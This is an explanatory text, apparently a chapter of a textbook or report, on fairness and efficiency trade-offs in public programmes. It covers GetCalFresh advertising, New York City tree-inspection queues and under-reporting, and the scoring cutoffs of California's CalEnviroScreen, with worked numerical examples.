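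The researchers surveyed 1,532 Democrats and Republicans. Each respondent saw all 15 possible pairs of six ways to divide the budget and chose one from each pair. Some saw costs at which one Spanish-speaking applicant was as expensive as three English-speaking ones, and others saw costs at which one was as expensive as six. The rest saw invented costs, for comparison. The table gives the share who preferred the division with the most applications, adjusted to match the US population.

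| | One to three | One to six |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 26% | 27% |
| Republicans | 46% | 48% |

So most people in both parties would give up some applications to reach more Spanish speakers. Democrats most often chose the division closest to 23%. Republicans had a less clear favourite.

Doubling the relative cost hardly changed the answers. This is hard to reconcile with the consequentialist assumption that the value of parity depends on how much people must sacrifice for it. Many respondents may have been applying a simple principle, such as matching the population, without weighing the cost. *Effectiveness, efficiency, and equity tradeoffs in public programs* (Meier, 2023) likewise finds that people generally judge public programmes intuitively, without making explicit trade-offs.

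Responses also depended on how the question was worded. When Koenecke and colleagues asked whether to recruit one Spanish speaker or several English speakers, most respondents in both parties chose the English speakers. The researchers consider this question a poor guide to policy because it offers only two extremes, and many people had preferred a division in between. The version with six English speakers also overstated how many would be lost for each Spanish speaker gained. By the daily figures above, moving the whole budget to Spanish advertisements would lose 29 English speakers and gain 10 Spanish speakers, or about three for one.

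GetCalFresh has since changed its advertising budget to make the share of Spanish speakers roughly match that of the population in poverty. The survey was in English and did not specifically recruit people who receive food benefits, so its results are better evidence of what the general public would accept than of what the people affected want.

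## Tree inspections in New York City: how large the trade-off is in practice

New York City's records of tree inspections make it possible to estimate how much efficiency a city would lose by making a service more equal. Surveys can't show this, though they can show how much efficiency people would give up for equality. Access here means waiting time rather than travel distance, so two boroughs have equal access if people who report similar problems wait equally long for an inspector.

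### From a report to an inspection

Residents report damaged trees online or by calling 311, the city's line for non-emergency requests. According to NYC Parks' *Managing Tree Risk*, a parks department inspector then judges how likely the tree is to fail, how likely it is to hit someone or something, and how much harm it would do. The resulting risk rating sets the deadline for a repair crew, which is 7 days after inspection for extreme risks and 28 days for high ones. Less serious work waits until resources allow.

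Crews usually meet these deadlines. In the 2025 fiscal year, NYC Parks completed 96% of the most urgent work and 99% of the high-priority work on time. The wait for the inspection is less predictable. The city publishes a target time for each type of request, known as a service level agreement. In general, such an agreement promises that

Pr(wait ≤ z days) ≥ β

Cities set target times for responding to problems. San Francisco, for example, aims to repair 90% of potholes within 3 days. New York's published times are 14 days for hazardous trees and 8 days for illegal damage to trees, even though hazards are more dangerous on average and inspectors reach them sooner in practice. *Redesigning Service Level Agreements* (Liu and Garg, 2024) reports that staff consider the published times too inaccurate to guide their work.

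An 8-day target also applies to fallen branches. The department took a first action in time on 83% of these requests in fiscal 2025, and on 80% in the first four months of fiscal 2026, according to NYC Parks. Its goal is 95%. These are citywide figures, so they don't reveal differences between boroughs. Liu and Garg's figures for 2019 do:

| Borough | Hazards: median wait | Hazards: share inspected | Illegal damage: median wait | Illegal damage: share inspected |
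|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronx | 2 days | 82% | 14 days | 81% |
| Brooklyn | 4 days | 86% | 10 days | 91% |
| Manhattan | 1 day | 73% | 4 days | 50% |
| Queens | 1.5 days | 84% | 26 days | 73% |
| Staten Island | 1 day | 70% | 6 days | 51% |

The median wait for hazards was well within the 14-day target everywhere, but inspectors took 38 days or more to reach a quarter of the hazards they inspected in Brooklyn. For illegal damage, the median wait in Queens was more than three times the target.

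The waits cover only requests that led to an inspection. Manhattan and Staten Island had the shortest waits, but they also left the largest shares of both types of request uninspected. If each uninspected request counts as a 100-day wait, as in Liu and Garg's simulations, the average wait for a hazard is about 28 days in Manhattan, which had looked fastest, and 17 days in Brooklyn, which had looked slowest.

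### How inspectors and priorities determine the wait

Liu and Garg model the inspections as a set of queues:

1. Reports of each type arrive at random in each borough and join a queue for that type and borough. The borough drops a fixed share of them without an inspection.
2. The city divides its inspectors among the boroughs.
3. Each borough guarantees every type of report a share of its inspectors, with larger shares for more urgent types. When one queue is empty, its inspectors help with the others. Within a queue, the oldest report comes first.
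4. A queue's spare capacity is the number of inspections guaranteed to it per day minus the number of reports per day that need one. The chance that a report waits more than z days is at most e^(−spare capacity × z).
5. To promise that 90% of inspections will happen within z days, the borough therefore needs spare capacity of at least 2.3/z, because e^(−2.3) is about 0.1.

Setting a service level agreement therefore means deciding where to put the spare capacity. If the city promises a shorter wait in one queue, it has to take capacity from another or hire more inspectors.

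Two measures rate each plan. Both start from the burden of a report, which counts reports that never get an inspection as well as those that wait:

burden = risk weight × (share inspected × promised wait + share not inspected × penalty in days)

*Efficiency loss* is the total burden of all reports in the city. *Equity loss* is the difference in burden per report between the worst-off and best-off boroughs, calculated separately for each type of report and then summed over all types.

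The *price of equity* compares the plan with the lowest efficiency loss to the best plan with no equity loss:

price of equity = (efficiency loss of the equal plan − lowest possible efficiency loss) / lowest possible efficiency loss

A price of 0.11 means equality adds 11% to the city's total burden. This corresponds to a price of fairness of 1.11, but measured in losses instead of benefits.

### Two boroughs and 20 reports a day

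Suppose borough A receives 4 reports a day and borough B receives 16. All reports are equally risky, the city never drops one, and it can carry out 20.6 inspections a day in total. If A's inspectors can handle 4.2 reports a day, their spare capacity is 0.2 and the average wait is 1/0.2 = 5 days. With 4 reports arriving each day and each waiting 5 days on average, A has 4 × 5 = 20 reports open at any one time. The efficiency loss is lower when fewer reports are open.

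| How the city divides inspections | Inspections a day in A and B | Average wait in A and B | Open reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to reports | 4.12 and 16.48 | 8.3 and 2.1 days | 66.7 |
| Fewest open reports | 4.20 and 16.40 | 5.0 and 2.5 days | 60.0 |
| A compromise | 4.25 and 16.35 | 4.0 and 2.9 days | 61.7 |
| Equal waits | 4.30 and 16.30 | 3.3 and 3.3 days | 66.7 |

The price of equity is 66.7/60 − 1, or about 11%. The compromise closes more than half of the gap in waits but adds only 3% to the number of open reports. Near the most efficient plan, a small shift of inspectors reduces waiting in A by almost as much as it increases waiting in B. The net increase in waiting from each further shift grows as the plan approaches full equality.

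In the first row, both boroughs have the same number of inspectors per report, which many people would call equal access, but people in A wait four times as long as people in B. This split also leaves as many reports open as the split that equalizes waits. A city that starts there can shorten the total wait and narrow the gap by moving inspectors to A. Waits grow very quickly as spare capacity runs out, so a badly understaffed borough adds a lot to both the total wait and the gap. Once A can handle 4.2 reports a day, the two goals conflict, because moving more inspectors there narrows the gap but adds more waiting in B than it saves in A.

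If the busier borough has the longer wait, every step toward equal waits also reduces the number of open reports. With 4.4 inspections a day in A and 16.2 in B, the waits are 2.5 and 5 days, and 90 reports are open. Equalizing the waits reduces the number of open reports to 66.7.

The price of equity is zero if the boroughs have the same number of reports and the same risks. With 10 reports a day in each, for example, the most efficient plan gives them equal waits. With 1 report a day in A and 19 in B, the price of equity is 39%. The most efficient plan makes each borough's spare capacity proportional to the square root of the product of its daily reports and their risk, while equal waits require the same spare capacity in both.

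Equal waits also produce unequal outcomes when risks differ. Suppose each borough receives 10 reports a day, but a tree in B is four times as likely to hurt someone each day it stands. Equal waits of 3.3 days would expose people in B to four times as much harm per report. To equalize the burden, the city would have to make A wait 8.3 days and B only 2.1. Liu and Garg's equity loss measures burden, so where risks differ, it is lower when harm is equal than when waits are equal.

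Hiring more inspectors reduces the conflict. In the first example, 3% more inspections would double the spare capacity and halve every wait. Equality would then add 3.3 open reports instead of 6.7, though that would still be an 11% increase.

### Replaying 2019 with different policies

The real department has no spare capacity. In 2019 it received 75,076 requests of the types studied and completed about 48,000 inspections. In late 2025 the Play Fair Coalition reported a backlog of more than 20,000 uninspected tree conditions and 35,000 unaddressed work orders in its *First 100 Days for Parks Agenda*, and blamed understaffing. Requests also surge after storms and vary with the season, but the queueing model assumes a steady average rate.

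Liu and Garg therefore simulated the department day by day. They kept the actual requests from 2019 and the number of inspections citywide each day, but varied how the department divided inspections among boroughs and request types and how often it dropped old requests. They searched thousands of policies by computer for those with the lowest losses. The risk weights were the same in every borough and ranged from 4, for pruning requests and roots that damage sidewalks or sewers, to 10, for hazards. They measured waits by the median.

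The researchers then tested the chosen policies on data from 2021 and 2022. They left out 2020 because a tropical storm that August dominated that year's data. The table shows how much each policy changed the loss compared with what the department actually did.

| Year | Measure | Most efficient policy | Most equitable policy | Balanced policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Efficiency loss | −20% | −10% | −19% |
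| 2019 | Equity loss | −18% | −57% | −55% |
| 2021 | Efficiency loss | −24% | −31% | −26% |
| 2021 | Equity loss | −34% | −54% | −48% |
| 2022 | Efficiency loss | −34% | −28% | −34% |
| 2022 | Equity loss | −38% | −47% | −51% |

All three policies beat the department's actual record on both efficiency and equity in every year. In 2019 the price of equity between the two extreme policies was 12.8%. The balanced policy achieved about 95% of the possible improvement in equity, with an efficiency loss only 1% above the lowest. In 2021 the policy chosen for equity was the most efficient of the three, so differences between years can outweigh the trade-off.

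The balanced policy would mainly change which requests the department inspects, not how many inspectors each borough has. No borough's share of inspections would change by more than 2.4 percentage points. The share of hazards inspected would rise from 70–86%, depending on the borough, to at least 95% in every borough. To make room, the department would leave most pruning requests uninspected. In the Bronx, it would inspect 10% of them instead of 85%.

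The balanced policy also leaves one very large inequality. For roots that damage sidewalks or sewers, it inspects 99% of requests in Manhattan and 11% in Queens, compared with the actual 2019 rates of 15% and 64%. A calculation from the inspection rates and waits that Liu and Garg list shows that the gap between boroughs for this type of request more than doubles and makes up about 70% of the remaining equity loss. The total loss still falls because the gaps for other types shrink so much, but Queens residents with broken sidewalks might not consider the result more equitable.

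The size of the trade-off depends on the risk weights. When the researchers rescored the same policies with equal weights for all types, the price of equity fell to 0.4%, but the policies were about 2% less efficient than the department's actual decisions. Squaring the weights raised it to about 32%. The improvement in equity depended much less on the weights, and the most equitable and balanced policies improved equity by at least 41% under all of them.

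The comparison may also overstate the harm done by the department's actual choices. Inspectors with too many requests tend to skip those that seem less urgent, whereas the loss counts every ignored hazard equally. The city has not adopted any of these policies and has not finished its own revision of the published times.

### Sharing inspectors across boroughs

NYC Parks is centralizing control of its staff, which would make it easier to send inspectors wherever requests pile up. In the simulation, pooling inspectors across boroughs reduced the efficiency loss by about 5% compared with the best policy that keeps them in separate boroughs, and also reduced the equity loss. The efficiency gain is smaller than the 12.8% price of equity, and much smaller than the gain from managing the existing borough teams better. The simulation ignores the time inspectors would spend travelling between boroughs,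 so the real benefit could be smaller.

The evidence that pooling brings only a small gain comes from the simulation. Liu and Garg expected this result because pooling matters less in their theory when boroughs are very different, but the theory alone doesn't establish it. With two boroughs and one type of report, pooling matters less than the price of equity only if one borough has more than about 93% of the reports. In the example with 4 and 16 reports a day, a single team would cut every wait to 1.7 days and the number of open reports from 60 to 33, a far larger change than the price of equity. A likely explanation for the small gain in the simulation is that pooling helps most when one team is idle while another is busy, and teams with permanent backlogs are rarely idle.

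### Estimating how long trees go unreported

All these waits start when somebody reports a problem. If a branch lies in the street for three weeks before anyone calls 311, an inspection the day after the call counts as a one-day wait. Storms make these unrecorded delays more important. According to *Perfect storm* (Gonella, 2026), the department completed 11,020 work orders for damaged or fallen trees in the first seven months of 2026, about twice the usual number, and it relies on residents to report the damage.

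Reports of tree problems, like arrest records in policing, leave out whatever nobody found. A neighbourhood with few reports may have healthy trees or residents who seldom report problems, and it is impossible to tell which from the number of reported incidents alone. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) solves this problem with duplicate reports. The first report proves that an incident exists, and how quickly further reports arrive shows how readily people there report it.

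They start counting just after the first report and stop when an inspector arrives or a fixed period ends. The estimated reporting rate is then

reporting rate = total number of duplicate reports / total days of observation

If people report independently and at a constant rate, the average time before the first report is one divided by this rate.

Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 50 reported fallen branches, observed for a combined 500 days. The first has 100 duplicate reports, or 0.2 a day, so a branch there lies for an average of 5 days before anyone reports it. The second has 25 duplicates, or 0.05 a day, and an average delay of 20 days. The method can also suggest how many incidents the city never hears about. If unreported branches disappear after 30 days, about 22% of all fallen branches in the second neighbourhood would go unreported (e^(−0.05 × 30)), so the total there would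 be about 64, while almost none would go unreported in the first.

The count has to exclude each incident's first report. Every incident in the records has at least one report, so including the first would make people seem quicker to report than they are.

The method works for problems that many people pass in public, but not for bedbugs in an apartment, where the only witnesses know one another. It also depends on staff recording duplicate reports. Some requests, such as a resident's wish to have a tree pruned, may never attract a second report. The model allows for this and estimates that about two thirds of incidents are of this kind, so the reporting rates are based largely on the remaining third.

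### Manhattan and Queens

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests made between mid-2017 and mid-2020. These are the estimated average delays before the first report, for a tree of average size:

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, high risk score | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, medium risk score | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Roots, sewer or sidewalk, low risk score | 111 days | 221 days |

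If inspectors in Manhattan and Queens both responded to reports of illegal tree damage in exactly 8 days, they would meet the published target equally. But inspections would come about 24 days after the damage in Manhattan and 39 days after it in Queens.

The differences are larger between smaller areas. Residents of downtown Manhattan report similar problems about three times as fast as those in parts of Queens. Reporting is faster in areas with richer residents, a larger share of college graduates and higher population density. A one-standard-deviation increase in the white share of residents is associated with a reporting rate about 6% higher, while a larger Black share is associated with a lower rate. These patterns hardly change when the model adjusts for density, so density doesn't explain them. Reporting rates also differed widely between neighbourhoods in Chicago, but some of the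 links with demographics were different.

Tropical Storm Isaias provided a test of the predicted delays, because most of the damage reported in the following days happened within a few hours on August 4, 2020. When the researchers sorted these incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the groups' average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88. For individual incidents, the correlation was only 0.20. The estimates are therefore much better for comparing groups of incidents than for estimating when a particular tree fell.

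The total delay combines the delays in reporting, inspection and repair. For the highest-risk problems, the median total was within 2 days in Manhattan and 14 days in Queens. Equalizing the total delays would make Manhattan's about twice as long and reduce Queens's to about 40% of its length. These figures, too, leave out requests that never led to an inspection, which were a larger share of requests in Manhattan than in Queens.

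### Equal waits from the day the tree fell

A city can make up for slow reporting by responding faster, but this changes the size of the trade-off. In the example with 4 reports a day in A and 16 in B, suppose people take 2 days to report a problem in A and 4 days in B. The ratios are roughly those of Manhattan and Queens. If the city equalizes the wait after a report at 3.3 days, the total delay is 5.3 days in A and 7.3 in B. To equalize the total delay, which is the fairer measure, at 6.6 days, the city has to respond in 4.6 days in A and 2.6 in B. This leaves 60.2 reports open, almost the minimum of 60 and fewer than the 66.7 under equal response times, because the borough where people report more slowly also has more reports.

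If A were the slow reporter instead, equal total delays would leave 84 reports open. The city would then have to respond more slowly to 16 reports a day in order to respond faster to 4.

Liu and colleagues suggest three ways to act on their estimates, all of which the department was considering:

- Put requests in order of when the damage probably happened, instead of when someone reported it.
- Spend more on responding to reports from neighbourhoods that report slowly.
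- Send inspectors to those neighbourhoods without waiting for a report.

The low correlation for individual incidents is a reason to prefer the last two. Even cutting inspection and repair to a day each in the Bronx, Queens and Staten Island would only bring their total delays close to Brooklyn's. To match Manhattan's delays without slowing service there, the city would need to find problems sooner in every other borough, through publicity or its own inspections.

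Inspections that don't depend on complaints also provide a check on the reports. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) combines 9.6 million New York reports with ratings from such inspections, which cover streets, parks, rats, food and consumer complaints. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (2023) instead uses reports from neighbouring areas to estimate where floods went unreported. Floods tend to affect neighbouring areas together, so if all of an area's neighbours report flooding, the area has probably flooded too, even if it has no reports. This reasoning works better for storm damage than for a single rotten tree, which can fall on a street where every other tree is sound.

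## California's pollution map: who qualifies when a score has a cutoff

Someone who reports a dangerous tree in New York may wait longer in one borough than in another, but an inspector usually comes. In California, a neighbourhood qualifies for the main share of the state's climate money only if it is on the state's list of "disadvantaged communities".

The money comes from companies that buy permits to emit greenhouse gases. By law, at least 25% of the state's proceeds must go to disadvantaged communities, and the California Environmental Protection Agency (CalEPA) decides which places qualify. It relies on CalEnviroScreen, a map that scores census tracts, which are statistical areas with a few thousand residents each. CalEPA's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) produces the map. According to CalMatters (2026), disadvantaged communities have received at least $7.2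 billion since 2015 for purposes including affordable housing, public transport and toxic clean-up.

### From 23 indicators to one score

OEHHA's *Model & Scoring* and the data notes at Source Cooperative, a public repository, describe the current calculation:

1. *Percentiles.* OEHHA ranks every tract on 23 indicators. Fourteen measure pollution, such as diesel fumes, traffic and hazardous waste, and nine describe the population, such as asthma, poverty and housing costs. A tract at the 80th percentile for traffic has more of it than 80% of tracts.
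2. *Averages.* It averages the percentiles within four groups: exposures, environmental effects, sensitive populations and socioeconomic factors.
3. *Two components.* Exposures and environmental effects make up the pollution burden, with effects counting half as much. A tract with 80 for exposures and 50 for effects gets (80 + 25)/1.5 = 70. The other two groups count equally towards population characteristics. OEHHA puts both components on a scale from 0 to 10.
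4. *One score.* It multiplies the two components, which gives a score from 0 to 100, and ranks the tracts again.

The top 25% of tracts, 2,259 of them, are disadvantaged communities. CalEPA's *Preliminary 2026 Designation of Disadvantaged Communities Pursuant to Senate Bill 535* (2026) adds three other routes:

- 9 tracts have no overall score, usually because few people live there, but are in the top 5% for pollution. Tracts of this kind often contain ports, airports or heavy industry.
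- 436 tracts overlap by at least a quarter with a tract that qualified under the previous version of the map.
- Lands under the control of federally recognised tribes qualify automatically, because tribes don't have to report much of the data that the score requires.

Without the tribal lands, the list has 2,704 of California's 9,106 tracts, or 29.7%. The law does not specify a percentage. CalEPA justifies its 25% cutoff partly by citing other measures of hardship, such as the 21% of households that spend more than half their income on housing. It also wants to include many burdened places without spreading the money too thinly. Those considerations would support 20% or 30% about as well.

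### How two tracts can swap places

Huynh, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Allocative Tradeoffs and Harms in an Environmental Justice Data Tool*, audited the previous version of the map, 4.0. Their earlier draft, *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool* (2023), gives an example of two tracts on either side of the cutoff: Tract A, with a pollution burden of 9.2 and a population score of 4.3, and Tract B, with 6.5 and 6.1.

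| Rule | Tract A | Tract B | Higher rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 9.2 × 4.3 = 39.56 | 6.5 × 6.1 = 39.65 | B |
| Average | (9.2 + 4.3)/2 = 6.75 | (6.5 + 6.1)/2 = 6.30 | A |
| Multiply, after adding diabetes | 9.2 × 4.3 = 39.56 | 6.5 × 6.05 = 39.33 | A |

Under multiplication, B qualifies and A doesn't. Averaging reverses their order because A's very high pollution can make up for its lower population score. Multiplication favours tracts that are fairly high on both. This fits CalEPA's definition of cumulative impacts, which combines pollution with whatever makes people more vulnerable to it. But it also means that a tract with extreme pollution may not qualify.

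The last row keeps multiplication and adds one indicator. Suppose B is at the 61st percentile on all its population indicators, and OEHHA adds diabetes to the three existing health measures. If B is at the 57th percentile for diabetes, its health average falls from 61 to 60 and its population score from 6.1 to 6.05. If A's diabetes percentile matches its health average, A's score stays the same and B loses its place, although nothing in the tract has changed.

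Percentiles can have a similar effect because they don't reflect the size of differences. On a typical indicator in version 4.0, the gap between the 60th and 80th percentiles was 0.6 standard deviations, while the gap between the 80th and 99th was 2.6. A tract at the 99th percentile for diesel and the 60th for traffic has a lower average percentile (79.5) than a tract at the 80th for both (80). With these gaps, though, the first tract is 2.6 standard deviations ahead on diesel and 0.6 behind on traffic, so it is ahead by 1.0 on average. Huynh and colleagues consider standard deviations the better choice for these data. Percentiles have the advantage that a single extreme reading can't dominate a tract's score.

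Giving indicators equal weight also doesn't give them equal influence. If one picks a designated tract and an undesignated one at random, education levels alone identify the designated tract 91% of the time. Pesticide exposure does so 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Education is closely correlated with many of the other indicators, so their effects on the score add up, while pesticide use is high in places that score low on many other indicators.

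### An audit of version 4.0

Huynh and colleagues rebuilt the model from its public documentation and reproduced all of its designations. They then varied whether the model scaled its inputs by percentiles or standard deviations, whether it multiplied or averaged scores, and whether it added survey data on conditions such as cancer and kidney disease. Of the 8,035 tracts, about 1,300 (16.1%) qualified under some combinations of these choices but not others.

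That figure includes every tract that changed status under any combination, so it overstates the effect of a single decision. Replacing percentiles with standard deviations changed the status of 5.3% of tracts. Because the list has a fixed length, about half of these tracts would join it and half would leave, so roughly one designated tract in ten would lose its place. However, the researchers tried only a few alternatives. Leaving out any one of the four groups of indicators changed between 7.4% and 16.9% of designations.

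The ranking is less stable near the cutoff than at the top. Depending on the model, a tract at the 75th percentile could vary over a range of 44 percentile ranks, compared with 18 for a tract at the 95th. The state can therefore be fairly confident that the most burdened tracts belong on the list, but not that the last few hundred do.

The researchers estimated how designation affects funding by comparing tracts just above and just below the cutoff. Tracts at the 74th and 76th percentiles should be alike in most respects, so a jump in funding at the 75th is evidence of designation's effect. They used scores from version 3.0 and grants from 2017 to 2021, since version 4.0 was too recent. Designation raised a tract's funding by 104% (95% confidence interval 62% to 145%). Across 2,007 designated tracts, that comes to $2.08 billion over four years, or about $1 million each.

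The percentage is more reliable than the total, because the total extends a comparison of tracts near the cutoff to tracts far above it. The researchers also had to divide some grants among tracts themselves, since those grants were recorded only by legislative district. The percentage stayed within a similar range when they changed the statistical method or left out high-speed rail, a huge project whose benefits extend well beyond the tracts it crosses.

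The funding discussed here is a form of access. The score ranks tracts by how badly off they are, not by how much a grant would help them, much as Los Angeles ranks homeless people by vulnerability. Doubling a tract's funding may do little to improve its residents' lung health.

### Why no version favours every group

Huynh and colleagues also built a full alternative model that used standard deviations, averaging and the extra health data. It would have designated 400 tracts that the official model left out, and they estimate that these tracts would have received another $632 million over four years. On average, the new list favoured tracts with more people of colour in poverty, but it included fewer people of colour overall.

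The health indicators involve a similar conflict. Version 4.0 used asthma, heart disease and low birth weight. Cancer and kidney disease are also related to pollution, so there is a good case for adding them. But low birth weight disproportionately affects Black infants, and adding other conditions would reduce its influence on the score. Tracts with large Black populations would therefore lose designations, even though cancer also disproportionately affects Black people, to a lesser extent than low birth weight does.

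The asthma indicator counts emergency room visits. Some immigrants use emergency rooms less, or come from countries where asthma is rarer, yet have other lung problems. Replacing this indicator with survey data on chronic lung disease would designate more tracts where at least 30% of residents are foreign-born.

No specification can benefit everyone, because each selects the same number of tracts, and adding one means removing another. If all tracts had the same population, every specification would also cover the same number of people, so a change that added 100,000 residents of one group would have to remove 100,000 residents of other groups. Real tracts vary in population, so the number of people covered can change slightly even though the number of tracts is fixed.

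The fairness criteria for predictions can't show which version is right, because equal opportunity can be checked only against a separate record of who is in need. Courts have a comparable record for attendance, since a defendant either appears or doesn't, but no record shows whether a tract is truly disadvantaged. If officials define the most disadvantaged tracts as those with the highest scores, every tract in need qualifies by definition, whatever the formula.

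This freedom also leaves room for abuse. Huynh and colleagues had a computer search for the weights and methods that would most help or hurt one political party, and found that the number of designated tracts in that party's districts could rise by 39% or fall by 34%. They did not find that anyone had done this, and OEHHA's openness about its methods makes such manipulation easier to detect. CalEPA must also hold at least one public workshop, but state law exempts the designation from the usual procedure for making regulations. The researchers recommend an outside committee of experts and community leaders.

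### Version 5.0 and the Bay Area

OEHHA released version 5.0 on July 1, 2026, after working on it with eight community organisations. It has new indicators for diabetes among adults and for small sources of toxic air pollution, such as gas stations and oil wells. It also uses the tract boundaries from the 2020 census, which added more than 1,000 tracts.

CalEPA says about 80% of the top tracts are the same as in version 4.0. In its *Responses to Major Comments on the CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Draft*, OEHHA counts only 183 tracts, or 2%, that moved by more than 30 percentile points. Of these, just 38 had been above the cutoff, and most of their declines came from new boundaries.

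Most of the objections came from the San Francisco Bay Area. A January draft had placed six tracts in San Francisco's Chinatown and Tenderloin neighbourhoods above the cutoff, but the final version placed them below it. In between, OEHHA had corrected some of the pollution data, partly in response to complaints from the Bay Area. It had accidentally left out, for example, a source of diesel fumes and a hazardous waste site with a wrong address. A spokesperson told CalMatters that the corrections caused "very minor changes" to indicator scores for some tracts in the region. Even if so, changes that small can decide whether a tract near the cutoff qualifies.

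Brightline Defense (2026), a San Francisco environmental group, calculates that 6.2% of Bay Area tracts score in the top quarter and that 9.2% qualify once the other routes are included, compared with 29.7% statewide. Demographic parity would require equal shares for every region, but the Central Valley may have worse air and more poverty, so the gap alone doesn't show unfairness. Brightline's more specific figures are stronger evidence. In the Bay Area, 249 tracts are in the state's top quarter for housing burden, but only 55 of them are designated, although the fund pays for affordable housing. A South of Market tract that no longer qualifies still ranks above the 75th percentile for diesel, traffic, clean-up sites, hazardous waste and overall pollution.

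Critics also say the score leaves out indoor air quality. Many poor San Franciscans live in single-room hotels with mould and bad ventilation, often next to expensive flats that lower the tract's poverty rate. Huynh told CalMatters that the map can't use San Francisco's indoor air data because there are no equivalent data for the whole state.

OEHHA replies that the map compares tracts across the whole state and does not measure need in absolute terms, so a place with serious problems can rank low. The agency accepts that gentrification can hide need. In one tract at Hunters Point, the site of a contaminated former naval shipyard, the population doubled between versions of the map, and OEHHA thinks wealthier people moved into new housing. Suppose 1,000 of a tract's 2,000 residents are poor, and 2,000 newcomers arrive, of whom 200 are poor. The poverty rate falls from 50% to 30%, while the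 number of poor residents rises from 1,000 to 1,200.

The office declined to change the model's weights or structure before version 6.0, which it plans to start working on in 2027. CalEPA received 41 numbered sets of comments on its own proposal, and many commenters asked for a longer list. CalEPA's final decision, *Disadvantaged Communities (DAC) Designation 2026* (2026), came in September and kept the same four routes. The numbers of tracts are also the same, according to OEHHA's *SB 535 Disadvantaged Communities*.

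### Either side of the line

San Francisco complained in its Environment Department's *Proposed Amendments to CalEPA's 2026 Disadvantaged Communities Designation* (2026) that one of the Chinatown tracts scored 74.52. That is about 43 places short of the cutoff of 75 in a ranking of 9,033 tracts. If designation still doubles funding, the state treats this tract and one at 75 as differently as it treats many pairs of tracts that have little in common. This would violate Dwork and colleagues' principle of treating similar cases similarly. The audit's estimate of the value of designation also depends on the similarity of tracts near the cutoff, since it compares tracts that differ little except in which side they fall on.

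The city suggested rounding scores to the nearest whole number, which would qualify this tract. But rounding would only move the cutoff to 74.5, and residents of a tract at 74.49 would have the same complaint.

The cutoff also separates people in similar need. Suppose two tracts each have 4,000 residents. The designated tract has 1,600 poor residents, and the other has 1,000, mostly in one block of cheap hotels. The first tract's 2,400 better-off residents can use a park funded by the main share, while the second tract's 1,000 poor residents get nothing from that share. Access per poor resident is unequal even if the score ranks the two tracts correctly. Smaller areas would separate the hotels from the expensive flats, although redrawing boundaries creates other problems. When Huynh and colleagues used finer data for income, education and other social indicators but kept the tracts, only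 1.9% of designations changed.

The legal minimum for designated tracts, 25% of the money, is about what an even split per resident would provide, because the top quarter of tracts has 24.8% of California's population. In practice the state spends much more on them, 48% according to Brightline.

### Softening the cutoff

*Sensitivity analysis.* OEHHA could publish the range of ranks each tract gets under reasonable alternatives, to show which designations are close calls. Such tests can also show that a disputed choice hardly matters. When CalEPA had to decide how much a new tract must overlap an old one to keep its designation, it found that any threshold between 15% and 50% gave almost the same number of tracts. The new map already marks tracts whose scores changed sharply and includes advice to consult local data. But a warning doesn't give a tract any funding, so someone still has to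 decide how to treat the doubtful cases.

The state could designate any tract that qualifies under at least one of several models. The carry-over rule does this with the current and previous versions of the model, and Huynh and colleagues found that an earlier form of the rule reduced the sensitivity of designations by 40.7%. Adding their alternative model would raise the reduction to 71.0% and lengthen the list of designated tracts by only 10%.

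The 2026 list is about 20% longer than the top quarter alone, so if the money is fixed and divided equally, each tract would get about 16% less. The previous version is also an odd choice for a second measure, because it relies on older data and can only help places that qualified before. It protects Hunters Point, as the local steering committee acknowledged in its *Public Comment on the Preliminary 2026 SB 535 Disadvantaged Communities Designation* (2026), but does nothing for the Chinatown tracts. The protection may not last. Brightline lists 25 Bay Area tracts that qualified under version 3.0, kept their status in 2022 and lost it in 2026.

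Brightline and the city proposed lowering the cutoff to include the top 35% of tracts, which would raise the Bay Area's number in the top group from 110 to 241. Brightline doubts that this would dilute the funding, since designated tracts still have to compete for grants, and the state already spends over 75% of the fund on disadvantaged and low-income communities, far above the legal minimum of 35%. That is a good reason to think the minimum doesn't determine how much these communities receive. But if designation helps tracts win grants, adding 900 more must take money from tracts already listed or those still off the list. The Center on Race, Poverty & the Environment (2026) warned that wider criteria could let in communities that aren't otherwise disadvantaged, and the California Environmental Justice Alliance (2026) asked CalEPA to release the analysis behind each option first. A 35%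 rule would also still treat tracts just above and just below the 65th percentile differently, despite their similar scores.

Funding could instead be graded, with a tract's share rising steadily from nothing at the 60th percentile to the full amount at the 90th. This would cost the same as giving the full amount to every tract above the 75th. The Chinatown tract, which gets nothing under the cutoff, would get 48% of the full amount, and a tract at the cutoff would get 50% instead of all of it. England grades its adjustment for avoidable deaths in a similar way.

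Grading works well for small errors, since a mistake of three ranks changes a tract's share by a tenth. It doesn't work for the disagreement between models that the audit found, because a range of 44 ranks centred on the 75th percentile runs from 53 to 97, or from no money to the full amount. Averaging over models would help more. A tract that qualifies under three of four models could receive three quarters of the full amount, and the total cost would not rise because each model fills the same number of places. However, the state awards most of this money through competitions for particular projects, so it would probably have to turn the fractions into extra points for applicants. Huynh and colleagues also mention a weighted lottery, which would even out the tracts' chances, but a ten-year clean-up can't depend on winning repeated draws.

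The law reserves at least another 5% of the fund for low-income communities and households anywhere in the state, and 5% for those outside a disadvantaged community but within half a mile of one. Brightline's figures imply that about 27% of the fund actually goes to low-income people outside the listed tracts. A poor family in Chinatown can therefore benefit from the fund even though its tract missed the cutoff.

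This remedy avoids the errors of averaging over a tract because it uses each household's own income. It works for rebates, bus passes and home insulation, which go to one household at a time. It is less useful against diesel fumes or contaminated soil, which affect everyone nearby. For programmes that serve a whole area, the state could rank places by the problem each programme is meant to solve, using housing burden for housing grants and hazardous waste for clean-ups. Each list would still have a cutoff, but a tract with severe housing costs would no longer lose a housing grant because its pesticide use is low.

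## Satellite poverty maps: unequal errors and the choice of boundaries

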